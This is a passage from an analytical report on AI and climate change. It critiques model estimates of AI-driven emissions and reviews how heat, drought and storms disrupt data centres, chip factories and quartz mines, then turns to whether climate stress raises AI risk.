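emissions before climate policy = (1 − *s*) × (*c* × *K* + *c*ₐ × *K*ₐ)

*K* is ordinary capital, such as factories and buildings, and *K*ₐ is AI capital. Their carbon intensities, *c* and *c*ₐ, are emissions per dollar of capital. AI applications cut total emissions by a share *s*, which grows with AI output but can't exceed 10 per cent.

AI also helps people adapt, for example through better flood forecasts. In the model, unlimited AI would remove 42 per cent of climate damage, and AI achieves half of that reduction by 2050.

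In the first of the model's two scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology. Income per person eventually grows by about 2.1 per cent a year, whereas growth in DICE without AI slows to 1.8 per cent by 2100. Not counting climate damage, people are about 4 per cent richer by mid-century and 14 per cent richer by 2100 than without AI.

In the second future, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 per cent a year. Ye and colleagues base this on three past industrial revolutions, which they calculate multiplied growth by 2.1 to 2.5. But the 2.5 figure comes from England in the age of steam, where productivity growth rose from about 2 to 5 per cent per decade. Annual growth therefore rose by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points in the model, so the historical comparison supports the second future less than the similar multiples suggest.

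### Results with little climate policy

Ye and colleagues first assume a low carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5 per cent a year to about $43 in 2100.

| Result | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |
| Highest warming after 2100 | 5.4 °C | 6.4 °C | 6.9 °C |

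If AI affects economic growth the way information technology did, it would raise emissions in 2100 by almost a quarter but add only 0.1 °C of warming by then. This is because warming depends on total emissions over time, and most of the extra emissions would come late in the century. The extra warming would later grow to 1 °C, though projections that far ahead are very uncertain.

The increase in emissions has three parts:

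| Billion tonnes in 2100 | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Savings from applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

These results only partly support the idea that growth matters more than data centres. Growth adds somewhat more than computing in the first future, but only about half as much in the second. In the second future, the planner initially puts so much money into AI that the rest of the economy shrinks and its emissions temporarily fall.

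The savings from applications are the remainder after adding up the other figures. In both futures they equal about 10 per cent of the emissions they reduce, which is the model's upper limit, so their size in 2100 is an assumption rather than a finding.

Ye and colleagues also calculated that, for AI to add no emissions, its applications would need to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28 per cent in the first future and 90 per cent in the second. For 2050, they compare the smaller cut to going from Cambodia's carbon intensity to Greece's, and the larger one to going from Pakistan's to Sweden's. The emissions figures for 2100 imply cuts of about 27 and 50 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure probably applies to the middle of the century, when AI is expanding fastest.

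Even the smaller cut is ambitious. The highest estimate of possible savings that Ye and colleagues use is 24 per cent, which comes from Stern and colleagues and covers only three sectors.

### What the added warming costs

Ye and colleagues compare the benefits of AI with its climate costs by expressing both as a permanent percentage change in consumption. A loss of 1 per cent means that people are as badly off as if they consumed 1 per cent less every year, forever.

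With little climate policy, AI like information technology is worth 7.62 per cent of consumption, and its climate costs are 1.59 per cent, about a fifth of the gain. In the other future, the gain is 87.18 per cent and the climate costs are 23.24 per cent, about a quarter of the gain. People are still better off with AI in both cases.

These shares probably overstate the harm that AI itself causes. Ye and colleagues compare every case, whatever its climate policy, with the same ideal world, in which AI does not add to warming. That world appears to follow DICE's temperature path under the best policy, which reaches 2.6 °C of warming by 2100. With little climate policy, warming reaches 3.4 °C even without AI. With AI that resembles information technology, that world is 0.9 °C warmer than the ideal one, but AI causes only 0.1 °C of the difference.

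In the model's damage formula, damage before adaptation is 0.3467 per cent of output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. An increase in warming from 3.4 to 3.5 °C therefore adds damage of about 0.2 per cent of output, while an increase from 2.6 to 3.5 °C adds 1.9 per cent. Later warming adds to both figures, but much of the 1.59 per cent loss probably comes from weak climate policy.

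The social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, rises in one of the two futures and falls in the other. The values in the table are in 2019 dollars and assume little climate policy.

| Year | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $84 | $61 | $105 |
| 2050 | $166 | $126 | $396 |
| 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |

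In the first future, AI helps people adapt, so each tonne does less harm than it would without AI. In the second, the economy is so large that even a small percentage of damage costs an enormous amount. (The paper's main text gives $425 and $4,107 for 2050 and 2100 in the second future, but in its detailed results those values belong to a run without adaptation.)

### Weak points of the model

Without AI, emissions rise to 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, about 50% more than the world emits today. This high baseline inflates the effect of faster growth, because each extra dollar of output or capital causes more emissions in a dirtier economy. If carbon intensity in 2100 were half as high, faster growth would add roughly 6.4 billion tonnes instead of 12.8 billion.

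A larger problem is that the model ties emissions to the value of capital. It has no energy sector, so it treats a steelworks the same as a hospital, and a data centre that runs on coal the same as one that runs on solar power. Ye and colleagues instead set in advance how fast the carbon intensity of each kind of capital falls. They assume that AI capital gets cleaner faster than other capital until 2050, but its value grows from $0.95 trillion in 2020 to $51.5 trillion in 2050. In the second future, computing alone emits about as much in 2100 as the whole world does now.

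The initial carbon intensity of AI capital is also doubtful. Ye and colleagues attribute 220 million tonnes of emissions to the AI sector in 2020, based on estimates for all data centres, but they estimate the sector's capital from investment in AI companies. The emissions therefore include ordinary cloud computing, while the capital leaves much of it out, so the initial carbon intensity is probably too high. If so, the error carries through to 2100.

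Ye and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for AI's benefits for adaptation. They assume that enough AI would halve the damage in some categories, including farming, health, water supply and catastrophes, and have no effect in others, such as tourism and migration. They also assume it would halve the damage to ecosystems, although better forecasts can't protect coral reefs from warming water.

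The choice of damage function affects the results most. In the main version, 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1 per cent. Ye and colleagues also try a milder version, with a loss of 2.1 per cent, and a much harsher one, in which 3 °C of warming slows economic growth by 0.6 percentage points every year. Lost growth accumulates, so losses over a century are far larger in the harsher version.

| Damage from 3 °C of warming | Share of AI's gain lost, information technology | Share of AI's gain lost, industrial revolution |
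|---|---|---|
| 2.1% of output | 5% | 25% |
| 3.1% of output | 21% | 27% |
| 0.6 points of growth a year | 106% | 45% |

With little climate policy and the harshest damage assumptions, climate costs exceed the entire benefit of AI whose economic effect resembles that of information technology. Those costs include harm from warming that would occur without AI. The result also depends heavily on whether warming slows economic growth or only reduces output, which economists still dispute.

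The shaded ranges around the paper's projections understate this uncertainty because they come from 2,000 simulations that vary only AI's help with adaptation, the savings from its applications and the speed at which AI capital gets cleaner. The paper is also a preprint, so its results are provisional until other economists review them. The finding that AI raises emissions when climate policy is weak is more reliable than the number of tonnes the paper projects.

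### With an optimal carbon price

In a second set of runs, the planner chooses the carbon price that makes people best off.

| Result | No AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2050 | $132 | $105 | $105 |
| Carbon price in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Highest warming by 2100 | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Climate cost of AI, share of consumption | none | 0.28% | 0.99% |

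Climate costs now cancel less than 4 per cent of the gain in the first future and just over 1 per cent in the second. These results are easier to interpret than those for weak policy, because both worlds being compared have the best carbon price.

The second future also supports the argument that growth can pay for cleaner technology. The planner spends about $95 trillion on cutting emissions in 2100, equal to 70 per cent of the world economy in 2020, and eliminates net emissions by then. Without AI, the planner still allows 23 per cent of emissions. But wealth alone does not cut emissions, since the same growth with a low carbon price produces 111.1 billion tonnes a year.

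Even with an optimal price, AI adds to warming. In the second future, warming is 0.7 °C higher than without AI, because the planner judges the benefits of growth worth the extra damage. If the planner must instead keep warming below 2 °C, climate costs cancel 10.6 per cent of the gain from AI in the first future and 3 per cent in the second, so AI is still well worth having in the model.

### The MIT Sloan study

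John Sterman of MIT Sloan and Jennifer Turliuk of Koru Labs used a different model. Their paper, *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a framework that is now part of En-ROADS, an online climate simulator. Users choose policies and assumptions, and the simulator calculates energy use, emissions and warming. Unlike DICE, it does not calculate the best policy.

In results that MIT Sloan publicised in August 2026, warming without new climate policies reaches 3.3 °C by 2100, and AI's own emissions cause roughly 0.1 °C of that. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25 per cent larger, warming reaches 3.6 °C, so the extra growth adds about three times as much warming as AI's own emissions do.

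The 25 per cent figure is an assumption, and the more optimistic forecasts are well above it. Climate Interactive, which develops En-ROADS with MIT Sloan, sets the extra growth from AI to zero in the simulator's standard scenario because estimates vary so much. Users can raise it but can't enter a negative value to represent AI harming the economy.

The 0.1 °C of warming from computing is probably too high. In the standard scenario, data centres emit about 0.4 billion tonnes in 2026 and just over 1.25 billion in 2100. If emissions rose steadily between those years, they would total about 60 billion tonnes and cause less than 0.03 °C of warming. The 0.1 °C may have been rounded up or may be based on faster growth in AI. The 2026 emissions figure also looks high, since En-ROADS has data centres using 810 TWh that year, while the IEA counted 485 TWh in 2025.

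Sterman and Turliuk also tested two technical improvements. Making AI four times as energy-efficient barely reduced warming, partly because of rebound. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes the second test, in which AI halved the cost of new nuclear power plants. Nuclear power replaced many coal and gas plants but also displaced wind and solar farms, so the climate benefit was negligible.

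Their other argument is that AI causes emissions now, while any inventions that reduce emissions will take years to spread. They call the difference a "carbon debt". Suppose AI adds a billion tonnes of emissions a year for 20 years and then cuts a billion tonnes a year for the next 20. Total emissions end up the same as without AI, but the world has been warmer in the meantime. Later cuts can't restore ice sheets that have melted or forests that have burned.

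En-ROADS doesn't model the emissions that AI applications may save or the extra oil and gas that AI may help companies find. Climate Interactive suggests approximating these effects by adjusting the simulator's settings for energy efficiency and fuel costs. The 3.6 °C result is therefore a projection for a world in which AI makes today's kind of economy larger without making it cleaner.

### Smaller effects by 2035

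The IEA looks less far ahead and finds a much smaller effect. It worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to estimate how much AI could raise productivity in individual tasks. The resulting growth would raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI.

The agency expects energy demand to grow less than output because most of the gains go to rich countries, especially the United States, and to services that rely on knowledge rather than heavy machinery. It also finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

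A 1 to 4 per cent increase in energy demand from faster growth could still cause more emissions than data centres. The IEA equates 1.4 billion tonnes with about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2035, so if emissions rose in line with energy demand, growth would add about 0.3 to 1.1 billion tonnes, compared with 0.35 billion from data centres. Cleaner power in rich countries would reduce the amount that growth adds. The IEA thinks known AI applications could save 3 per cent of energy use, which is within the 1 to 4 per cent range, so growth alone could cancel those savings.

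One of the lower estimates comes from *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund that models AI's effect on the world economy and energy markets. It finds that AI raises global emissions by 1.2 per cent and American emissions by 5.5 per cent if renewable power and transmission lines expand slowly under current policies.

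### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the length of time considered. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 10 per cent larger after ten years but about twice as large after 75. Estimates for 2035 can therefore be small even if AI eventually has a very large effect.

The studies also differ on how much growth AI will cause. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a productivity gain of at most 0.66 per cent over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add up to 1.3 percentage points to growth every year, or about 14 per cent over ten years. The second estimate is more than twenty times the first, and none of the climate models can narrow that gap.

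The results are closer when the assumptions about growth are similar. An economy 14 per cent larger by 2100 adds 0.1 °C in DICE-AI, including the effects of computing and applications, and one eventually 25 per cent larger adds 0.3 °C in En-ROADS. The timing of the growth could explain part of the remaining difference.

The two models' estimates differ much more for computing. In DICE-AI's milder scenario, computing emits 9.9 billion tonnes in 2100, about eight times as much as all data centres emit in En-ROADS's standard scenario. The En-ROADS estimate is more plausible because the model calculates electricity use and multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the grid, which is closer to how data centres cause emissions. Still, nobody can know how much computing people will use in 2100.

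### Explosive growth and waste heat

Some scenarios assume much faster growth than any of these studies do. They are speculative, because no economy has ever grown that way.

The usual argument that AI could speed up economic growth is that machines can multiply faster than people. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including building more robots and chips, higher output would allow a larger robot workforce, which would raise output further. Shortages of energy and minerals, and the time it takes to build factories, would slow this down. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models such scenarios by combining the growth of computing power, the automation of tasks and the response of investment, but it does not include the climate.

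An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would double in less than three years and be almost 14 times as large after ten. Emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 93 per cent over that decade just to keep total emissions level. The IEA's reasons for expecting modest energy demand would not apply, since robot-driven industry would need large amounts of steel, copper and electricity.

Emissions might grow much more slowly than output, however. Oil wells, coal mines and gas turbines would probably be hard to expand by 30 per cent a year. Robots might also build solar panels more quickly than gas plants. An industrial explosion could therefore lead to very high emissions or an unusually fast switch to clean power, and existing models are little help in predicting which.

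Even an economy without carbon emissions would eventually face another limit, because almost all the energy people use turns into heat. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts, or about 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. In DICE's climate equations, each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.76 °C. Today's waste heat therefore causes about 0.03 °C of warming, and 33 times as much would cause about 1 °C.

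| Growth in energy use | Time until waste heat causes 1 °C of eventual warming |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | about 180 years |
| 4% a year | about 90 years |
| 30% a year | about 13 years |

How much heat energy use adds to the planet depends on the source. Nuclear fission and fusion add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Wind turbines add almost none, because the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels add some if they are darker than the ground they cover. Waste heat escapes into space fairly soon after people stop producing it, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant keeps warming the planet for centuries.

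## How heat, drought and storms affect AI's infrastructure

Most of the effects described so far are those of AI on the climate, but a hotter climate can also cause physical damage that interrupts the data centres, power stations, factories and mines AI depends on. The documented interruptions have been short, and climate change only partly explains them.

### Heat and cooling

A data centre has to move heat from its chips to the outside air. Heat flows unaided only from something warmer to something cooler, so on a hot day the fans and pumps work harder and chillers (large refrigerators) do more of the cooling. Every cooling system has a design limit, the highest outdoor temperature at which it can keep up with the heat from the servers. Above that limit, operators may have to switch servers off.

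Households turn on their air conditioning at the same hours that data centres need more cooling. In June 2026, temperatures of around 38 °C in Turin overheated underground cables and caused repeated power cuts, according to Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*. The article also puts cooling at about 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity use. That figure probably describes older buildings, since all overheads together take 20 per cent at a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use) of 1.25.

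Heat and drought also disrupt power stations. In the summer of 2025 the French utility EDF shut down a nuclear reactor at Golfech because the river that cools it was getting too warm. In August 2022 a drought roughly halved hydropower output in the Chinese province of Sichuan, which gets most of its electricity from dams, and officials closed factories for more than a week to save power for homes.

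### The London failures of July 2022

On 19 July 2022 the temperature in London reached 40 °C, and several cooling systems failed at once in a Google data centre. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that trouble began at 14:33 London time and that engineers cut the power at 18:05 to prevent damage to the machines. They repaired the cooling in 4 hours and 8 minutes, but restoring services took 18 hours and 23 minutes, and the last cases took over 35 hours. The shutdown stopped about 35 per cent of the virtual machines (computers that customers rent as software) in one of the region's three zones. Engineers had also mistakenly steered internal traffic away from all three zones, which spread the disruption.

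Oracle had a similar failure that day. Two of its cooling units broke down when they had to run "above their design limits", according to ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*.

The worst damage was at Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust whose two data centres, designed to back each other up, failed in the heat on the same afternoon (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023). Most of its clinical systems went down, and staff needed several weeks to restore them. Planned surgical admissions fell to 71 per cent of their usual level, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. Forecasters had predicted the heat a week ahead. In its review, the trust blamed poor cooling, ageing equipment, confused responsibilities and a slow response on the day, and called the failure potentially preventable.

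Climate change made the heatwave at least ten times more likely. Willshire, in *Climate change made UK heatwave more intense*, reports estimates of the added heat of 2 °C from climate models and 4 °C from weather records. These estimates apply only to the weather, not to the cooling failures. Without the added heat, London would still have reached perhaps 36 to 38 °C, and weak cooling systems might have failed anyway.

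It happened again on a smaller scale in June 2026, when chillers failed at a Portsmouth hospital's data centre. The hospital postponed some appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*. But cooling can fail without a heatwave. In July 2026 a cooling failure in the Netherlands interrupted some Google services for almost 15 hours, and Google Cloud traced it to a voltage drop lasting three thousandths of a second.

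### Taiwan's drought of 2021

Chip factories need very pure water to wash silicon wafers. TSMC alone uses about 150,000 tonnes of water a day, according to Taiwan Insight's *Water Nexus* (2025). Taiwan relies on typhoons to fill its reservoirs, and in the 2020 season, for the first time in 56 years, no typhoon made landfall.

By 2021 reservoirs in Taiwan had fallen below 5 per cent of capacity, according to *Taiwan drought*, a United Nations University report from Interconnected Disaster Risks. Low water caused outages at hydropower plants. The government stopped irrigating 74,000 hectares of rice and told chip makers to use up to 15 per cent less water.

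MSCI's *How Climate Change Affected Thirsty Chipmakers* examined 31 chip plants and found that 97 per cent of their owners' operations faced water cuts of 5 to 17 per cent at some point from October 2020 to June 2021. The cuts averaged 8 per cent, and the companies reported no lost production.

They managed this mainly by recycling water and using less of it. Woo's *Taiwan Faces Unprecedented Prolonged Drought* reports that TSMC also ordered more than 100 water tankers, which a Taiwanese newspaper thought might cost up to 500 million yuan (Woo probably means New Taiwan dollars). If each tanker carried 20 tonnes, 100 of them could replace 8 per cent of TSMC's current water use by making about six trips a day each, so tankers can cover rationing. They could not cover an empty reservoir, because replacing all of the water would take 75 trips a day each.

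TSMC could easily pay for these measures. It spent NT$2.8 billion on water-saving equipment and its upkeep in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2021). Together with NT$500 million for tankers, that was about 1 per cent of the NT$303 billion in cash it held at the end of that year.

Farmers bore more of the burden than chip makers. Taiwan's government has made farmers leave land unplanted in every serious drought since 2002, and Taipei Times (2026) argues that the compensation it pays them effectively subsidizes chip makers. The chip industry's resilience therefore comes partly from its priority over other water users.

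Scientists have not shown that climate change caused the drought. The UN University presents it as an example of the effects of climate change, but its *Technical Report* by Narvaez, Janzen and colleagues (2022) is based on a review of literature, news articles and interviews, which can't separate the effects of warming from natural variation. Taipei Times (2024) quotes an expert who blamed the drought on high pressure linked to La Niña, a natural cooling of the tropical Pacific. In *Facing Advancing Global Warming and International Pressure*, Hsu also considers La Niña the likely cause of the failed spring rains, though he says droughts seem to have become more frequent.

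Future droughts in Taiwan could be worse. A scientist quoted by PreventionWeb says typhoon landfalls there could halve by the end of the century, but cautions that research is limited. TSMC expects the longest dry spell in Hsinchu, where it has many of its factories, to lengthen by about 14 per cent by 2081–2100, from 40 days to about 46. It also estimated that a drought every ten years would reduce its annual revenue by 0.7 to 1.1 per cent on average. If that average includes the years without drought, a single drought would cost 7 to 11 per cent of a year's revenue, far more than the 2021 drought did.

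Taiwan was short of water again in June 2026. Officials put Hsinchu on a yellow warning, but Wccftech's *Taiwan Is Facing Its Worst Rainfall in 75 Years* reported no threat to industrial supplies. In July 2025, record rain caused floods and delayed construction, according to Swiss Re's *Climate Change Risk*. In its list of natural hazards, though, TSMC reports actual losses from earthquakes, which are unrelated to the climate.

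### Storms, floods and the quartz mines

Much of the world's purest quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Manufacturers make it into crucibles, the heat-resistant pots in which they melt silicon for chips and solar panels. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and the two mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September. Sibelco restarted production about two weeks later. The Quartz Corp said its stocks and those of its customers were large enough to prevent a shortage in the short or medium term. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study the causes of extreme weather, estimated that climate change had made Helene's rainfall about 10 per cent heavier.

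A longer closure at Spruce Pine would have strained the chip industry's stockpiles. A local storm there could disrupt the whole industry, but only if it stopped production for longer than the stockpiles lasted.

Floods can stop data centres for much longer than heat does. In May 2024 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre flooded for 30 days, and several data centres shut down. *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025) finds that some on high floors, above the water, also shut down after a week, and that generators were hard to keep running and supplied with fuel. It recommends placing backup data centres 30 kilometres away on higher ground. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had more than doubled the likelihood of such heavy rain, while El Niño also contributed.

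A power cut can harm a chip factory more than a water shortage can. When a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung's factory in Austin lost power and needed more than a month to return to normal. Scientists disagree about whether warming affects such cold spells.

### How many sites are exposed

*Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) compares the locations of 4,147 American data centres with monthly data on local water supplies. Nearly 75 per cent face water stress in at least one month of the year, about 30 per cent face extreme stress in at least one month, and 12 per cent face stress all year. These figures describe competition for local water and don't show how many data centres would have to shut down, because some use little water and others have priority over farms for it.

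*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites figures showing that 43 per cent of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress, and that the share may reach 45 per cent by the 2050s. The small increase suggests that the exposure comes mostly from where companies have already built, not from future climate change. According to the same paper, 72 per cent of Chinese data-centre capacity is in water-scarce regions. The paper also reports that withdrawing 14 million litres a day would take 0.05 per cent of what the Missouri River can supply, but 104 per cent of what Arizona's Salt River can.

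Companies that sell risk ratings and insurance give more alarming figures. First Street, which models climate risk for investors, found that 79 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity faces elevated risk from hazards such as floods, wind and wildfire, according to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026). Hale (2026), in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard*, reports that over half of capacity is at risk from heat, drought and water stress. Neither figure measures how likely a typical site is to fail or how often it would stop. Losses that insurers have paid for are firmer evidence. Severe weather caused about a third of the losses on Zurich's policies for American data-centre construction over the past three years, although unfinished buildings are easier to damage than finished ones.

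### Saving water takes electricity

Many large data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which takes little electricity. Dry cooling, which blows air over sealed pipes, uses no water on site but needs more power, and most power stations use water.

The table compares the two cooling methods for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. Talukder and colleagues give an American average of up to 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour generated, and they test PUEs from 1.2 for evaporative cooling to 2.0 for inefficient dry cooling. The 1.5 litres evaporated on site is an illustrative assumption. In the last two rows, each litre used where water is scarce is multiplied by 5, following their method of weighting water by local scarcity.

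| Litres per kWh of computing | Evaporative, PUE 1.2 | Dry, PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the data centre | 1.5 | 0 |
| At power stations | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Weighted total, data centre in a dry area | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Weighted total, power stations in a dry area | 12.3 | 13.5 |

Dry cooling saves a lot of scarce water in the first weighted case but uses more in the second. In both, it uses 25 per cent more electricity. An increase of that size across all the world's data centres would add about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Talukder and colleagues recommend dry cooling mainly where water is scarce locally but not at the power stations, and where the PUE stays at or below about 1.5. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) warns that annual averages can misrepresent this trade-off, because water and electricity needs change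 with the seasons.

Better equipment eases the trade-off. Some new servers can use cooling liquid as warm as 45 °C, according to Patria.cz. Liquid that warm can still lose heat to outside air at 40 °C, so a closed loop, which recirculates the same liquid, could work without evaporation even on London's hottest day. Rainwater can also help. In simulations by Talukder and colleagues, it supplied up to 100% of the cooling water in rainy places, but much less in Phoenix and Denver, where water is scarcer.

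### What adaptation costs

The 1 GW campus in the earlier example has 500,000 chips and uses 7 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.25. If dry cooling raised the PUE to 1.5, the campus would need another 1.4 TWh a year. That electricity would cost $84 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, the price for large industrial users in parts of the American South, or $280 million at $200, roughly the cost of power from onsite gas. If each chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the chips cost $3 billion a year, so the extra electricity would cost 3 to 9 per cent as much as the chips. Shutting down for a week every year would waste about $58 million of chip time, or 2 per cent of the chips' annual cost.

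An AI company can pay that, but it may find it harder to get the power, because the campus needs up to 200 megawatts more at the hottest hours, when the grid has the least power to spare. Backup generators can cover a short shortage if fuel keeps arriving, and stockpiles can replace supplies from a closed mine. Neither can replace water from a river that has run dry, so the choice of site matters more than any equipment.

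Companies sometimes choose riskier sites, seemingly because cheap land and quick access to power matter more to them than the weather. An executive at the insurer Zurich, quoted by Patria.cz, says that 64 per cent of the data-centre capacity now under construction is outside the traditional hubs, in places such as west Texas and Tennessee, where tornadoes and hail can destroy roofs and cooling towers. Nearby backup sites offer limited protection, since *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (2025) finds that neighbouring American districts tend to face the same natural hazards.

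### Slower AI or more concentrated AI

Climate damage could make AI safer if it slowed development and gave researchers and governments more time to prepare, but the effect would have to be much larger than anything so far. If weather stopped every AI data centre for a week each year, which is far worse than any stoppage on record, computing would fall by about 2 per cent. The capacity of specialised AI data centres has recently tripled in 18 months, and at that rate it grows by 2 per cent in ten days. Ordinary delays matter far more. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030.

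A long interruption to chip production in Taiwan would slow AI development noticeably, but the 2021 drought didn't come close to causing one. Such a delay would improve safety only if people used the extra time for safety work. Companies short of chips could still improve their software, and a government that lost more of its chip supply than a rival did might feel more pressure to hurry.

The other possibility is that damage concentrates computing among fewer companies. Large companies can spread their work over many regions, buy tankers and outbid others for power, while smaller operators can't. The London hospitals fit this pattern, since they spent part of their emergency money on backups in a commercial cloud. In the opinion piece *AI, energy and geopolitics*, Esposito worries that a handful of companies already control much of the world's computing and that drought threatens their cooling,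 but he doesn't measure whether one affects the other. Climate damage probably adds little to concentration among the companies that build the most capable AI, because the price of chips and the need for scarce engineers are much stronger causes.

Outages could also weaken human control of AI directly. The same failure that took down the hospital trust's clinical systems also took down the intranet it needed to coordinate its response. In a similar way, an AI company could lose the system that monitors its AI agents while the agents keep running in another building. None of the cases here involved agents running unmonitored, and a company can prevent it by making its agents stop whenever monitoring stops.

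The evidence therefore suggests that heat, drought and storms slow the AI build-out slightly, by raising costs and causing brief interruptions, but don't measurably change the danger from AI. Concentration is somewhat more plausible than a useful delay, but it would occur mainly among hospitals and other ordinary computing users, who have little influence over how dangerous the most advanced systems become.

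## Whether climate stress makes AI more dangerous

Climate change could indirectly make AI more dangerous by leaving governments poorer, more hostile to each other or too busy to supervise AI properly. Researchers who study global catastrophes have suggested this for years, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord popularised the idea of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He measures a risk factor by how much the total existential risk over the next century would fall without it. He puts that total at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Climate change directly contributes about one in 1,000, the same as nuclear war, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

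Climate change's indirect contribution could be larger. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guesses that climate change indirectly adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to the total risk. He suggests that even moderate warming might strain governments enough to raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by a tenth. If the 10 per cent estimate for AI risk already includes that increase, the risk would be 9.1 per cent without climate change, a difference of 0.9 points, which is close to the top of his range. At the bottom of the range, climate change would raise AI risk by only about a hundredth. Ord calls these numbers very rough.

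He thinks climate change adds to other dangers mostly by reducing the capacity to deal with them. It occupies people who could work on those dangers and uses up states' limited willingness to cooperate. He is more doubtful about scenarios where two disasters strike together, because two independent events with a 1 per cent chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening.

A rare climate disaster matters more if it worsens a risk that is already large. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would raise the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the total risk. If the same warming raised AI risk from 10 to 15 per cent, it would add 0.25 percentage points.

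Ord has since written that climate risk has fallen, partly because countries have emitted less than they would have without climate policy and partly because new evidence suggests the planet is less sensitive to emissions than scientists feared. Both changes should also make climate change a smaller risk factor.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) are more worried about the worst cases. They describe risk cascades, in which one failure sets off others. For example, a drought might lead governments to ban food exports, which could raise prices abroad and bring down a weak government there. They also describe latent risks, which do little harm in normal times but become serious in a crisis. A country might cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack on its power grid in a mild spring but not during a heatwave.

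Kemp and colleagues propose a research programme and don't estimate how likely such cascades are. Their main examples are conflict, disease and financial crises rather than AI. They map where extreme heat in 2070 would overlap with today's unstable states, and mark the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. A similar map for AI would look less alarming, because most of the companies building the most capable systems are in the United States and China, which both have strong governments.

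### Grading the links

The claim that climate stress makes AI more dangerous depends on several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warming causes economic loss and displacement | Strong on direction, disputed on size |
| Loss and displacement cause conflict within countries | Moderate, with a small effect so far |
| They cause war or less cooperation between major powers | Weak |
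| War or less cooperation makes AI more dangerous | Plausible, mostly from analogy |
| Climate stress makes AI more dangerous | No direct test |

Food is one of the clearer sources of economic loss. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, which found a 7 per cent yearly chance of harvest losses above 10 per cent at 2 °C of warming, and an 86 per cent chance at 4 °C. *Intersecting Futures 2026* (2026), from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, warns that staple crop yields could fall by 36.6 per cent by the end of the century if farmers do not adapt. Farmers usually adapt, though not always successfully.

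Displacement is harder to project. Kemp and colleagues estimate that by 2070 around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with 30 million now. That estimate is based on fairly high emissions and population growth, and it measures exposure to heat rather than migration. The World Bank has estimated that climate change could lead up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. Migration within Bangladesh or Nigeria may put pressure on local governments, but it has little influence on how an American company tests an AI model.

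### What the conflict research found

Researchers argued for years about whether climate affects armed conflict. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question by interviewing 11 leading experts for six to eight hours each and then bringing them together for two days. The panel included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, who had been among the fiercest opponents in the debate, according to New Security Beat.

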